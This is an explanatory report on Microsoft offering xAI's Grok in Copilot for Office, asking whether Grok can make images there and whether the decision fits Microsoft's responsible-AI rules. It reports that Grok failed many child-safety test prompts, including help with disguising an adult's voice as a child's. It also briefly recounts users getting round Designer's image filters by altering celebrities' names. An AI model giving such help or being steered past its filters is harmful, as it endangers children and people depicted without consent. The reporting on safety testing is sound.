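Many text models also accept pictures and can describe a photograph or answer questions about a chart, but they reply in text and can't return an altered photograph. They can draw only by writing instructions that other software turns into shapes. In the tests for Office Watch's *PowerPoint AI Images Tested*, PowerPoint's image generator kept failing, so Copilot built the requested street protest out of shapes and text on the slide. This method produces something much closer to a diagram than to a realistic picture of a real person.

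### The Grok models Microsoft offers

Microsoft has not announced which version of Grok is in Copilot, but its other releases narrow the possibilities. Grok 4.1 Fast, the version in Copilot Studio, generates only text. GitHub lists Grok 4.5 as accepting text and images. Grok 4.6 accepts both and produces text, according to *grok-4.6*, its page in Microsoft Foundry. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned, or further trained, version of Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.5 presumably produces only text too.

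Grok 4.6 is a reasonable guess for the model in Copilot, since xAI had released it a month earlier and had just postponed its successor. Microsoft could also have started with an older, cheaper model. None of the candidates seems able to produce images, so the choice makes little difference here. It matters more for safety tests, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

It is less clear whether Grok in Copilot accepts pictures. Grok 4.6 can, but Copilot would have to pass them on, and Microsoft does not appear to have said whether Copilot does.

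Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, doesn't appear to be available through Microsoft Foundry. In July, the model directory LLM Reference listed only Vercel and xAI as providers. This is weak evidence because the directory is incomplete, but Microsoft, which has publicized its other Grok releases, also doesn't appear to have announced Grok Imagine. If Foundry did offer it, developers could use it, but that alone would not put it in PowerPoint.

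### One request in PowerPoint, step by step

PowerPoint is the application to examine because Office Watch found that it had the most powerful image tools in Copilot. Suppose an employee selects Grok there and asks for a picture of a city at night. Microsoft's application card for Copilot, a document about how the product works and where it can fail, describes how Copilot handles a request. The February 2026 version gives GPT and Claude as examples of Copilot's models but doesn't mention Grok, so applying the card to Grok is an inference, even for steps that Microsoft has documented for Copilot in general.

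1. The employee types the request and Copilot receives it. Microsoft has documented this step. The September reports add that the employee can choose Grok from the menu or leave the choice to Auto.
2. Copilot prepares the request. It can add material from files the employee already has permission to open, and it may use a language model to fill out a vague request. It also gives the model a system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt. Microsoft has documented all of this for Copilot, and Windows Central reported that Microsoft's system prompts cover Grok as well. The wording of those prompts isn't public.
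3. Copilot sends the prepared request to the text model. Microsoft has documented this step too. The idea that Grok runs on xAI's own computers is an inference from xAI's status as a subprocessor. In Foundry, Microsoft hosts Grok 4.6 itself.
4. Grok replies in text, either declining or writing a description for an image generator to work from. This step is an inference. Microsoft's documentation does not explain which model writes the description when a user has selected Grok.
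5. Copilot checks the reply. It uses classifiers, programs that flag categories of harmful text, along with security and privacy checks. If a classifier flags something, Copilot may withhold the reply or steer the user to another topic. It also generates commands, presumably including the one that asks for a picture. Microsoft has documented the checks and the command generation, but not how they work for pictures in particular.
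6. A separate image generator draws the city. Microsoft has documented that PowerPoint uses separate image models. That this stays the same when the user has selected Grok is an inference, though a fairly safe one.
7. The image generator's own controls screen for harmful pictures, and Copilot puts the result on the slide. Microsoft has documented that these controls exist and that Copilot returns a response to the application. Their exact order is an inference.

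Whether Grok can make the picture depends on step 6, on which several sources agree. Since May, PowerPoint users have been able to choose among image models from OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Microsoft "and more", according to *PowerPoint* (2026), an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap. Office Watch found two of OpenAI's GPT-Image models, Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 and Black Forest Labs' Flux.2 Flex in a separate menu under the choice of text model, and its *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in PowerPoint?* treats choosing a text model and choosing an image model as separate decisions.

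Microsoft's help pages are somewhat out of date and use different names for the component that generates images in PowerPoint. *Add an image to your presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint* credits the images to Designer's Image Creator, a Microsoft design tool, while *Copilot in PowerPoint image suggestions FAQ*, last reviewed in June 2026, still names OpenAI's older DALL·E. Neither page names Grok as the image generator.

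### What Grok could still affect

Selecting Grok could still make some difference to the images, because the text model may be one of the places where Copilot stops a bad request. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that handle both text and images, distinguishes model-level refusals, where the model writes that it won't help, from system-level refusals, where the software around the model blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. If Grok declines fewer sexual requests than GPT or Claude, Copilot would get fewer model-level refusals, and Microsoft's classifiers and the image generator's controls would have to block more requests.

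The safety of PowerPoint's image tools depends heavily on how well they refuse harmful requests, whichever text model the user has chosen. *UniSAFE* found that when GPT-5 gave a harmless result to an unsafe request, it had usually refused rather than made a safe picture. The open-source models in the test never refused. An image system may therefore be able to draw something harmful even if it normally declines to.

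Microsoft says it tested its image creator on offensive and malicious prompts. Its application card also lists sexual content among the risks it tested for in Copilot, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules. The card describes these tests as using text prompts and does not mention the situation that caused the trouble on X, in which someone supplies a photograph of a real person and asks for a change. Microsoft may well have tested that too, but it has not published results showing how often its controls succeed. When it added Flux.2 Flex to PowerPoint in the spring, it told administrators that existing compliance controls remained unchanged, according to itelio's *Flux.2 Flex model availability in PowerPoint for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

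Even so, Copilot works very differently from Grok on X. On X, xAI controlled the text model, the image generator and the filters, and its sister service published the result under the victim's own post. In PowerPoint, xAI supplies at most the text, and the picture stays in a file until someone shares it. If Copilot did produce a sexualized picture of a colleague, the user could still send it around the office.

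Microsoft also adds content credentials to pictures people make with Designer's editing features in Copilot. These credentials are information in the file that identifies the picture as AI-made or AI-edited. They could help someone investigate an abusive image, but they don't prevent people from making one.

### xAI's add-ins are a different product

An employee could also have Grok in PowerPoint through xAI's own add-in, which does offer images. Launched on 16 June, three months before Microsoft's release, the add-in turns an outline into a full set of slides with research, diagrams "and even images", according to xAI's *Grok for PowerPoint* (2026). The announcement does not name the model that makes the images. It is probably Grok Imagine, although the add-in might also find existing pictures on the web.

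The add-in is subject to xAI's terms, and Microsoft's system prompts and classifiers presumably don't apply to it. xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* allow people as young as 13 to use Grok with a parent's permission. Customers on business plans would be subject to different terms.

Like the Excel add-in, the Word version requires a paid Grok plan, according to SpaceXAI's Marketplace listing. The listing also warns that the add-in can read and change the user's document and send data over the internet.

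Anyone worried about people making sexual images in PowerPoint therefore has more reason to ask about the add-in than about Grok in Copilot. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether the add-in would sexualize a photograph, and xAI may have restricted it as much as its other products, or more. Microsoft distributes the add-ins through its Marketplace, so it has some responsibility for them, as Apple does for the apps in its store.

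### Tests of Grok's text

A model that can't generate images can still write sexual material, harass someone or help an adult manipulate a child. Outside researchers have tested Grok 4.1 Fast for this, which is older than Grok 4.6 and may or may not be the version in Copilot.

The most relevant test, *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), covers child safety. It gave seven models 500 written prompts in twelve categories. Some prompts came from imagined children who were lonely or in crisis, and others came from people trying to harm children, for instance by impersonating a trusted adult or blackmailing a child with sexual images. A model failed if its answer made harm easier to carry out or more likely, and passed if it declined, calmed the situation or pointed the user to better help.

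Grok failed on more than 30% of the prompts, about as often as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 failed much less often than GPT-5.4. The figures are averages of three runs, and the gap between the best and worst models was large compared with the variation between runs.

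Grok was especially weak when a child seemed mentally ill or emotionally dependent on the AI, and it readily joined in risky role play. These failures are serious for a consumer chatbot but less relevant to Word, where few children will have a Copilot license and an administrator who has switched Grok on. When Grok failed, it mostly produced something the user could use, such as a script or computer code, and that matters more in an office application. In one case it gave detailed technical help to someone who wanted to make an adult's voice sound like a child's. Microsoft's classifiers might have blocked that answer in Copilot, but the test didn't include them.

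The grading may be biased. Three AI models judged the answers, but one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, accounted for 70% of each score, and Claude models did well. The researchers did check the automated grades against people's judgments, and the AI judges agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another (0.55 and 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 was also a judge and came last, so being a judge didn't guarantee a good result.

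*CAREBench* also deliberately excluded requests to describe or generate sexualized minors, so it can't show whether Grok would write sexual material about a child. It measures how often a model gives unacceptable help, and an answer could fail without being extreme. It doesn't cover images.

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that all of them could produce harmful text in each of the study's 15 categories, one of which was sexual content.

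These results don't support singling out Grok's text as uniquely dangerous. On child safety, Grok 4.1 Fast did better than GPT-5.4, which belongs to a series that Copilot already used. But it still failed about a third of the time, far more often than Claude, so the results don't show that it is safe. The researchers tested the models directly, without Copilot's system prompts and classifiers. Microsoft is best placed to measure how much those reduce the failures. It says it tests models before release, as it did with Grok 4 in 2025, but it has not published comparable figures for Grok in Copilot.

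### Sexual requests in Copilot without Grok

The contractors who complained of sexually explicit prompts were comparing edited pictures, so their accounts show that people were already asking Copilot for sexual changes to photographs. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report published two weeks after the release, drew on internal documents about their work. At least hundreds of people do this work, and the prompts they see include requests to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge a woman's breasts and put people into sexual positions. One contractor reported a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls.

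In a typical task, the contractor sees the user's request, the original picture and two edits by Copilot, and picks the better edit, according to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026). Microsoft hired the contractors to judge quality, not to report abuse. One complained of having to focus on "what model generated the appropriate bust size".

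These reports are about Copilot in general and provide no evidence against Grok. Cox describes the Copilot chatbot and does not connect the pictures to Grok or to the preview in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A text model could not have made the edits. The reports do suggest that Copilot sometimes carried out such requests, since the contractors were comparing finished pictures. They don't show how often it did, how many requests it blocked, or how many of the people in the pictures had consented. An anonymous worker called many of the prompts "dubiously consensual", based on the pictures and the wording. There is also no sign of a public flood of images like the one on X.

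A Microsoft spokesperson responded that the company uses customer data as its terms describe, "including to improve our products and enforce our code of conduct", according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026). The quoted statement doesn't explain why Copilot was producing sexual edits or what Microsoft was doing to limit them.

### How far the technical reply answers the critics

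The technical reply's first claim, that Grok in Copilot can't generate images, has much better evidence than its second. Microsoft's descriptions of the models and the separate image menu in PowerPoint both support it. Nothing public contradicts it, so a critic who says that Microsoft put xAI's undressing tool into PowerPoint is wrong.

The second claim is that Microsoft's safeguards will deal with whatever Grok writes and whatever images Copilot's other models generate. That may be mostly true, but Microsoft describes AI services as fallible and says that blocking all inappropriate content is difficult. The contractors' reports are a reason to want figures on how well the safeguards work, particularly against requests for shorter or tighter clothes that don't mention nudity. Researchers had found that most of the abusive requests on X were like this.

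Neither claim addresses the complaint that Microsoft is rewarding xAI, or making it look respectable, by doing business with it. The claims also don't remove the doubt about whether xAI is a careful supplier, and the child-safety results on Grok's text lend some further support to that doubt.

The first claim also depends on which image models Microsoft offers, and Microsoft can change that. The roadmap's "and more" leaves room for other models, and xAI already sells an image model to developers. If Microsoft added Grok Imagine to PowerPoint, Grok could generate images there, and the case for Grok in Copilot would depend on safeguards whose success rate nobody outside Microsoft knows.

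## Does the decision fit Microsoft's own rules?

Adding Grok to Word, Excel and PowerPoint does not appear to break any rule Microsoft has published. Microsoft's AI standards cover how AI behaves in its own products, and none clearly requires it to refuse a supplier because of what the supplier's other products do. Critics have a better case if they appeal to the principles behind the rules, or point out that Microsoft reportedly slowed the release of a Grok model in 2025 after the chatbot praised Hitler on X.

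### What the rules cover

The most important text is the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal requirements for AI. Microsoft wrote it in 2019, updated it in 2022 and had rebuilt it by the time it published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The Standard requires Microsoft's own teams to identify, measure and reduce a product's risks before release.

The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds. Microsoft counts Copilot among its applications even when Copilot uses other companies' models, so Grok in Word presumably comes under this chapter. The Deployer Chapter covers whole applications from other companies that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public.

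The Deployer Chapter comes closer to examining a supplier. A team reads the developer's documentation, considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and may look at how the developer monitors the application after release. But these steps all concern the application Microsoft wants to use, so as Microsoft describes the process, a team could complete it without asking what the developer's other products had done.

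Some products need a further check, called a Sensitive Use review. The triggers include a foreseeable use or misuse that could cause significant psychological injury, and a threat to people's human rights. These ought to cover a tool that undresses strangers in photographs, but probably not a model that drafts memos. Microsoft did, however, conduct this review for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for a user. It has not said whether Grok in Copilot had one.

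Microsoft also has rules for its customers. It says organizations must follow its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct and individuals must follow the conduct section of the Microsoft Services Agreement. These rules forbid using Microsoft's services to make nonconsensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. An employee who got Copilot to undress a colleague in a photograph would break the rules, but the rules don't cover what people do with Grok on X.

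Microsoft's supplier code applies to xAI itself. It requires suppliers to obey the law and respect human rights, but only while they are doing business with Microsoft or on its behalf. A critic could fairly reply that a company should respect human rights whoever its customer is.

Microsoft has also made public promises about both kinds of images. In April 2024, it signed child-safety principles organized by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, under which AI companies agreed to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain their models. On 12 September 2024, the White House announced that Microsoft and several other companies had voluntarily agreed to test their models to prevent them from producing image-based sexual abuse, and to keep such images out of their training data. Microsoft released Grok in Word two years later, on 12 September 2026.

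OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two suppliers on Copilot's menu, made both sets of promises, but xAI was not an original signatory of either. Microsoft didn't break its promises by choosing xAI, because each company's promises covered only its own models and services. Still, one might expect a company that takes these promises seriously to ask its suppliers to make them too. Microsoft has not said whether it asked xAI.

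Microsoft's Global Human Rights Statement comes closest to covering a supplier's conduct. Microsoft calls the statement foundational to its AI principles and says it is informed by the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Guiding Principles, which date from 2011, companies should address harms "directly linked to their operations, products or services by their business relationships", even if they did nothing to cause them.

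xAI is clearly one of Microsoft's business relationships. The harder part is the link, because as far as anyone knows, the people who made the images on X did not use anything Microsoft supplied. Buying from a company that causes harm elsewhere isn't usually enough. Counting the general support that Microsoft gives xAI as a customer would stretch the word "directly" quite far.

| Text | Date | Whom it binds | Does it cover a supplier's other products? |
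|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Standard | 2019, rebuilt by 2026 | Microsoft's teams | Not as Microsoft describes it |
| AI services code of conduct | In force in 2026 | Customers | No |
| Supplier code | In force in 2026 | Suppliers, in their business with Microsoft | Not directly |
| Child-safety principles | April 2024 | Signatories, including Microsoft | No |
| White House commitments | 12 September 2024 | Signatories, including Microsoft | No |
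| Global Human Rights Statement | In force in 2026 | Microsoft | Only if the harm is linked to Microsoft's business |
| Responsible AI Transparency Report | 1 September 2026 | Nobody, since it describes Microsoft's practice | No |

### What Suleyman ruled out

At a conference in Menlo Park, California, on 23 October 2025, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said of erotic chatbots, "That's just not a service we're going to provide." His remark might seem to set a stricter standard. Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*, contrasted it with what xAI and OpenAI were doing. xAI offered subscribers a version of Grok that could take the form of a young woman resembling an anime character, and OpenAI had just announced erotica for verified adults.

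By then, Microsoft had been selling access to Grok for five months and had relied on OpenAI's models for years. Suleyman did not propose to drop either company. The promise was about Microsoft's own services from the start, so offering xAI's text models in Word doesn't contradict it, though adding an erotic Grok companion to Copilot would.

Suleyman's reasoning is harder to limit in this way. If sexual chatbots are dangerous enough that companies should avoid them, it seems odd for Microsoft to have no public view of a supplier that sells one, especially after that supplier let people undress strangers in photographs. But a remark at a conference isn't company policy, and Charles Lamanna, not Suleyman, runs Copilot for Office.

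The Standard now includes a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which addresses a related worry. It requires techniques to prevent human-like behavior in AI and sets boundaries meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it, with extra protection for young people. Like the rest of the Standard, the policy applies to Microsoft's products and not to the companions xAI sells in its own app.

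### Microsoft's own failures with AI images

In January 2024, AI-made sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced some of them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Users had got around its filters with tricks such as altering celebrities' names. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images, but it strengthened the filters.

In March 2024, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had been testing Copilot's image tool, took his concerns to the Federal Trade Commission. The tool had produced sexualized images of women in violent scenes, as well as images of teenagers with assault rifles and underage drinking. Nover's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* reports that CNBC got similar results. In response, Microsoft blocked some of the terms that had produced the images, including "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty".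 This was a crude fix, since people can describe the same picture in other words.

The image tool ran on OpenAI's technology, but Microsoft changed its own product rather than leave the problem to OpenAI. That fits the Standard, under which Microsoft is responsible for what a supplier's model does inside a Microsoft product. This would include anything Grok writes in Word.

Microsoft has since become more systematic, at least by its own account. Microsoft describes how it tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in fall 2025:

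1. The developers filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse material out of the training data.
2. They tested the model without safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful images, particularly when someone was trying to get around its training.
3. They added filters for both the user's request and the finished picture, tested the model again, and added further filters for the borderline cases they found.
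4. They reviewed child safety separately. The model sometimes drew children when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline", so the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

For MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, staff also reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and found very few that might be harmful. Microsoft says its safety system blocked all sexualized content involving children. But both models create pictures from written descriptions, so these tests provide little evidence of how Copilot handles an uploaded photograph of a real woman, which is the situation contractors described when they reported sexual edits in Copilot.

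The account also includes few figures. For instance, Microsoft doesn't report how many harmful requests got past the filters. But it does explain what the developers worried about, what they found and what they changed. Microsoft has published nothing similar about Grok in Copilot.

Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns. It does not connect the change to Jones, but an employee who objected to the Grok release would now have a clearer way to raise the objection than Jones had in 2024.

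### The Grok 4 delay

The release of Grok 4 is the best test of whether a supplier's public failures affect Microsoft's decisions. In July 2025, the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X, and days later Musk introduced Grok 4. Microsoft was preparing to offer the new model in its cloud. The posts caused alarm inside the company, according to unnamed sources in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*.

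Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they are released. Earlier in 2025, Nadella hurried engineers to add R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then pushed to have Grok 3 ready for Microsoft's developer conference. Microsoft moved much more slowly with Grok 4. It spent July trying to make the model produce unacceptable output, and in August it was planning a private preview for a handful of customers.

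Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available in September. It said it had worked with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design", and that the model had gone through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". Content filtering was on by default. Microsoft also warned customers that this was "not a deploy and forget model" and advised them to add their own checks and monitor its output. Microsoft's customers waited two to three months longer for the model than xAI's.

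The episode suggests that a supplier's public failure can affect when Microsoft releases a model and how closely it examines the model beforehand. xAI had blamed the posts on a change to the code around the Grok account on X and said the underlying model was not at fault. Microsoft could have accepted that explanation and released Grok 4 on schedule, but it evidently wanted to check the model itself.

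There are reasons not to give this too much weight. Microsoft never publicly confirmed why it waited, and the poor early test results could explain much of the delay without the posts. The posts were also a direct warning about the product Microsoft was about to sell, because Grok 4 writes text and the problem was with text. There is no sign that Microsoft made the model's release conditional on xAI fixing anything on X.

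Part of the story is even less helpful to critics who cite it as a precedent. In August, while Microsoft was preparing the private preview, Grok made news for generating nude images of Taylor Swift, and images of her had already embarrassed Microsoft a year and a half earlier. This was much closer to the 2026 scandal than the Hitler posts were. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available the next month, and its announcement did not mention the images. The Hitler posts seem to have made Microsoft more cautious about Grok, but there is no evidence that the nude images did.

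### After the image scandal

No one appears to have reported a similar delay after January 2026. Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio on 19 February, five weeks after X announced its new rules on images of real people. xAI had released that model in November 2025, so the wait was about as long as for Grok 4. The scandal may have contributed to the wait, but ordinary scheduling could explain it just as well.

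By August, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub seems to have been adding new models quickly. Enterprise DNA, a software vendor, cited Grok 4.6's arrival in GitHub Copilot as an example of companies adding new models within days. A vendor's blog is a weak source, and GitHub Copilot is for programmers. But if the account is right, Grok 4.6 was handled faster than Grok 4 was a year earlier.

Microsoft says generally that models pass reviews before release. It has not said who tested Grok for use in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, whether outside experts took part, what the tests found, or whether the reviewers considered Grok's nonconsensual sexual images.

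Microsoft could have explained the decision in its transparency report, which it published on 1 September 2026, eleven days before the Copilot release. The report doesn't mention Grok or xAI. That is understandable for Copilot, because the report's review figures stop at the end of June. But the period they cover includes the releases of Grok 4 in the cloud and Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio.

Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. Some of these were presumably about Grok. The first figure is about ten reviews every working day, so reviews are routine at Microsoft, but the figure doesn't show how thorough any of them was. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system then assigns requirements based on its risk. Grok in Word could have had a fairly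 light review because it is a text assistant, or a demanding one because of Grok's history.

Microsoft was more open than this about Copilot Cowork. It named the main risks, explained that its red team had helped identify them, and described the safeguards it added. Cowork also started in the Frontier program, in late March, and reached general availability in June. Offering Grok through Frontier first is therefore normal practice, not a sign of special caution about xAI.

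Microsoft published no scores in the report even for Cowork, so its failure to publish Grok's results is partly its usual practice. But when it announced Grok 4 in 2025, Microsoft told customers it would continue to "disclose new safety scores" for that model. Although the promise did not cover later versions or other products, customers who read it could reasonably have hoped for some figures when Microsoft added Grok to Word.

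### Two readings of the rules

On the narrow reading, Microsoft is responsible for how AI behaves in its own products, and a supplier is responsible for everything else the supplier does. This reading fits the wording of the rules and how Microsoft has applied them. Microsoft took responsibility when OpenAI's image model caused trouble in Copilot, and it kept buying from OpenAI after Suleyman criticized the kind of product OpenAI was planning.

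A practical argument also supports this reading. Microsoft can test a model, but it can't police everything its suppliers do. A rule against working with companies whose other products cause harm would be hard to apply fairly, because people would disagree about which harms were serious enough. If sexual chatbots had disqualified a supplier in October 2025, Microsoft would have had to drop OpenAI, whose models Copilot depended on.

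The broader reading is based on the purpose of the rules. One of Microsoft's AI principles is that "People should be accountable for AI systems". Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the transparency report that how Microsoft acts "as a technology provider" helps determine whether people trust AI. Choosing which companies' models go into Word is surely part of that role. According to the report, customers in regulated industries also want confidence in their AI supply chain, and xAI is part of that chain in Copilot.

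Microsoft also treats intimate image abuse as a problem beyond its own software. It worked with Childnet, a nonprofit, on educational materials about how AI is used for this kind of abuse. If Microsoft thinks schools need help with the problem, it should probably also consider a supplier's part in it when choosing suppliers.

The narrow reading still better describes what the rules require. The accountability principle is about keeping people in control of AI systems, and reading it as a ban on buying from xAI would take a lot of interpretation. The broader reading works better as an argument that the rules have a gap. Microsoft has detailed requirements for its own image generators but apparently none for deciding whether a company that was careless with a different image generator should supply Copilot.

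Microsoft could respond to a supplier's public failures without refusing to work with it. The Grok 4 episode suggests it could do this by testing the model more thoroughly, releasing it gradually and telling customers something about the process. Microsoft released Grok in Copilot gradually and may well have tested it more thoroughly, but it told customers almost nothing about the process.

Microsoft would have somewhat more to do if the UN principles applied. Under them, a company linked to a harm through a supplier should use whatever influence it has to reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Microsoft has not said that it raised the images with xAI, and none of its published rules clearly required it to.
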